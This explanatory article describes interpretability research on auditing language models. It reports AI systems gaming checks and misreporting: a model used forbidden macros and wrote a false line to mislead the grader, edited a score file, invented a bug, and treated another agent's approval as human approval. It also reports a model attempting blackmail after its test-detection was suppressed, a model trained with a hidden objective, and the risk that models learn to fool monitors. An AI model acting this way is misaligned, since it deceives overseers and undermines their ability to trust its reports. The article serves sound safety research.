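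Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether the model uses these directions. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the list although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Other abilities didn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

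Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which computations will pass through the J-space. They point out that a model might carry out a well-practised kind of misbehaviour without using the J-space, so an unremarkable list of words is only weak evidence that the model will behave well. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the company that built the models, though it has released its code. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

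One experiment with a model organism looks like an early warning. MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and finally went through safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made its replies begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed terms such as "fake" and "secretly", which were essentially absent in a model without this training. These terms were already common once the model had trained on the documents, before any reinforcement learning.

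But the documents were about cheating, and the fine-tuning study found that activations can carry traces of a model's training subject on unrelated text. The words may therefore reflect what the model was trained on and be of little use for predicting what it would do. Testing a model that was trained on documents about cheating but did not go on to cheat would help separate the two explanations.

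### An auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective so they could test auditing methods on it. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases while concealing why. Auditors succeeded if they discovered that the model knowingly exploited errors in reward models. This discovery would also give them reason to expect the model to act on the other five biases, whereas a list of the behaviours seen so far would not.

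Marks and colleagues gave some teams access to the model's internals and others only black-box access. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some interpretability tools enabled auditors to win in earlier experiments, but by helping them trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. AI agents acting as auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them.

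Real misalignment may not come from a few incriminating documents that an auditor can find, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with NLAs and SAEs trained only on general text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the game. Without access to the target's training data, it won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations that described this as exploiting a known bias.

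If runs were independent, ten at these rates would have a 72–80% chance of at least one win, but somebody would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones. The NLA also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the target, with some of the target's knowledge of the invented study. An NLA trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

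Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and an NLA did not improve their results. More importantly for forecasting, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, though it helped them explain a behaviour they had already seen.

### What audits found before release

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in another language. One replied in Russian to a user who wrote in English about drinking vodka at night. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into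 English with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples.

Here internal analysis led the researchers to guess correctly about something in the training data that they had not yet seen, but it did not forecast the model's behaviour. The explanation of this transcript is also less certain than it sounds, because Gurnee and colleagues found no specifically Russian words before "vodka" when they examined the transcript with the Jacobian lens. Either the lens missed something or the NLA's text included something that was not in the activation.

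Other cases concern misconduct. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a task that the model had to complete without macros (small automated scripts). The model used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it had not. The NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned that purpose.

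In a transcript from the Opus 4.6 audit, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. In another, the model had a second agent approve its action and treated this as approval from a person, while the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "unsafe". When the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, the lens showed "fake" shortly before the model wrote any word about deception.

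All these analyses began with a transcript in which the model had already done something wrong. They help explain the misconduct, but they don't estimate how often it would recur after release. If developers wanted to use "fake" or "fraud" as warnings, they would first need to know how often those words appear in honest work, such as when a model examines a suspicious invoice. Collecting these statistics with NLAs would take a lot of compute. NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million.

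### When the model detects the test

Developers use safety tests to forecast how a model will behave in real use. A forecast of good behaviour can be wrong if the model behaved well only because it had detected the test. Internal analysis could reveal this problem even when the model's answers do not.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the emails, so the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and fragments. After that, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

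The original runs alone give 95% confidence that the rate of blackmail in this scenario was below about 1.7%. The intervention shows that this rate depends partly on the model's assessment of the scenario. But 7% isn't a forecast for real use either, because the situation was contrived, the researchers chose the words from the same six prompts they tested, and removing the directions may have changed more than that assessment. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. The result supports the narrower prediction that Sonnet 4.5 would sometimes attempt blackmail in a similar scenario that it took to be real. Black-box testers could check this by writing more convincing scenarios.

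Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 appears to detect a test without saying so. They obtained NLA explanations for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model detected the test in 16% of transcripts from a destructive coding test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

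Transcripts from real use give an idea of how often the method raises false alarms. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. Because the method checks 50 tokens, small errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently of the others, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also misses cases, since in the blackmail test it flagged fewer transcripts than were flagged from the model's own written remarks.

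The measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from treating them as tests. They caution that the measure is useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested. It also does not show how the model would behave if it did not detect the test. Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would be simpler, but the researchers prefer NLAs because the model might notice new clues when asked, or answer dishonestly.

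Results from the Jacobian lens partly agree with those from the NLA. A lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" ranked a position the NLA had flagged above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. This agreement makes it less likely that either method is producing noise, but both could still flag a discussion of testing when the model does not believe it is being tested.

The readings could also become less reliable if developers trained models on them. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach worries that rewarding models for harmless-looking explanations would encourage them to satisfy the reader. A clean reading would then no longer be good evidence of good behaviour.

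### A prediction about training

In the J-space study, Gurnee and colleagues also predicted behaviour from their account of the mechanism. If a model reasons silently with representations of words it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does without interruption. To test this, they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" to 10,000 partly completed tasks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on replies that reflected on ethical principles, never on how to continue the tasks.

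They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise coding sessions in which an agent had invented a bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means fully admitting that the bug was invented and 1 means presenting it as real. In a test with hidden instructions to deceive users, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

The prediction was right in situations where the model was never asked the training question. But someone unaware of the J-space might also have expected training on honest reflections to make a model more honest. The ablation is better evidence for the researchers' account. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score on the coding summaries from 0.07 to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. On the deception test, it raised the trained model's score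 from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so the effect was less specific to the trained model. In both tests, the account predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

These results are relevant to a disagreement about what interpretability research should aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach, in which researchers work on safety interventions and measure progress on proxy tasks, from an ambitious one, in which they work towards complete mechanistic understanding. Google DeepMind has turned towards the pragmatic approach, judging methods by how useful they are on concrete tasks.

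The auditing game supports the pragmatic case that developers can use a method before anyone understands the whole network, if it helps to catch problems and somebody has measured its errors. An NLA is as opaque as the model it describes, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. It still helped auditors win when sparse autoencoders, which are easier to analyse, did not. Sparse autoencoders had already brought little gain over simple probes.

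The limits that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe support the ambitious case. NLAs describe what an activation contains at one point, but not the algorithm that produced it or how later layers will use it. Some information may also be impossible for the model to put into words. For example, a model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour (a backdoor), even though mechanistic methods can detect it. An auditor who relied on explanations in words could then fail to predict what the model will do when the trigger appears.

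The pragmatic approach also depends on choosing good proxy tasks. A method could get better at finding objectives that researchers have planted but remain poor at finding those that arise in ordinary training, especially if planted objectives leave unusually clear traces. The ambitious approach does not require a proxy task but may take far longer to produce anything a developer can use.

Before a model's release, three teams could forecast how often it will misbehave in specified kinds of conversation. One team could use any internal signs it finds useful, another only mechanisms it can explain, and the third black-box tests. Conversations that users agree to share after the release could then show which team's forecasts were closest. Anthropic already compares its evaluations with conversations shared in this way.
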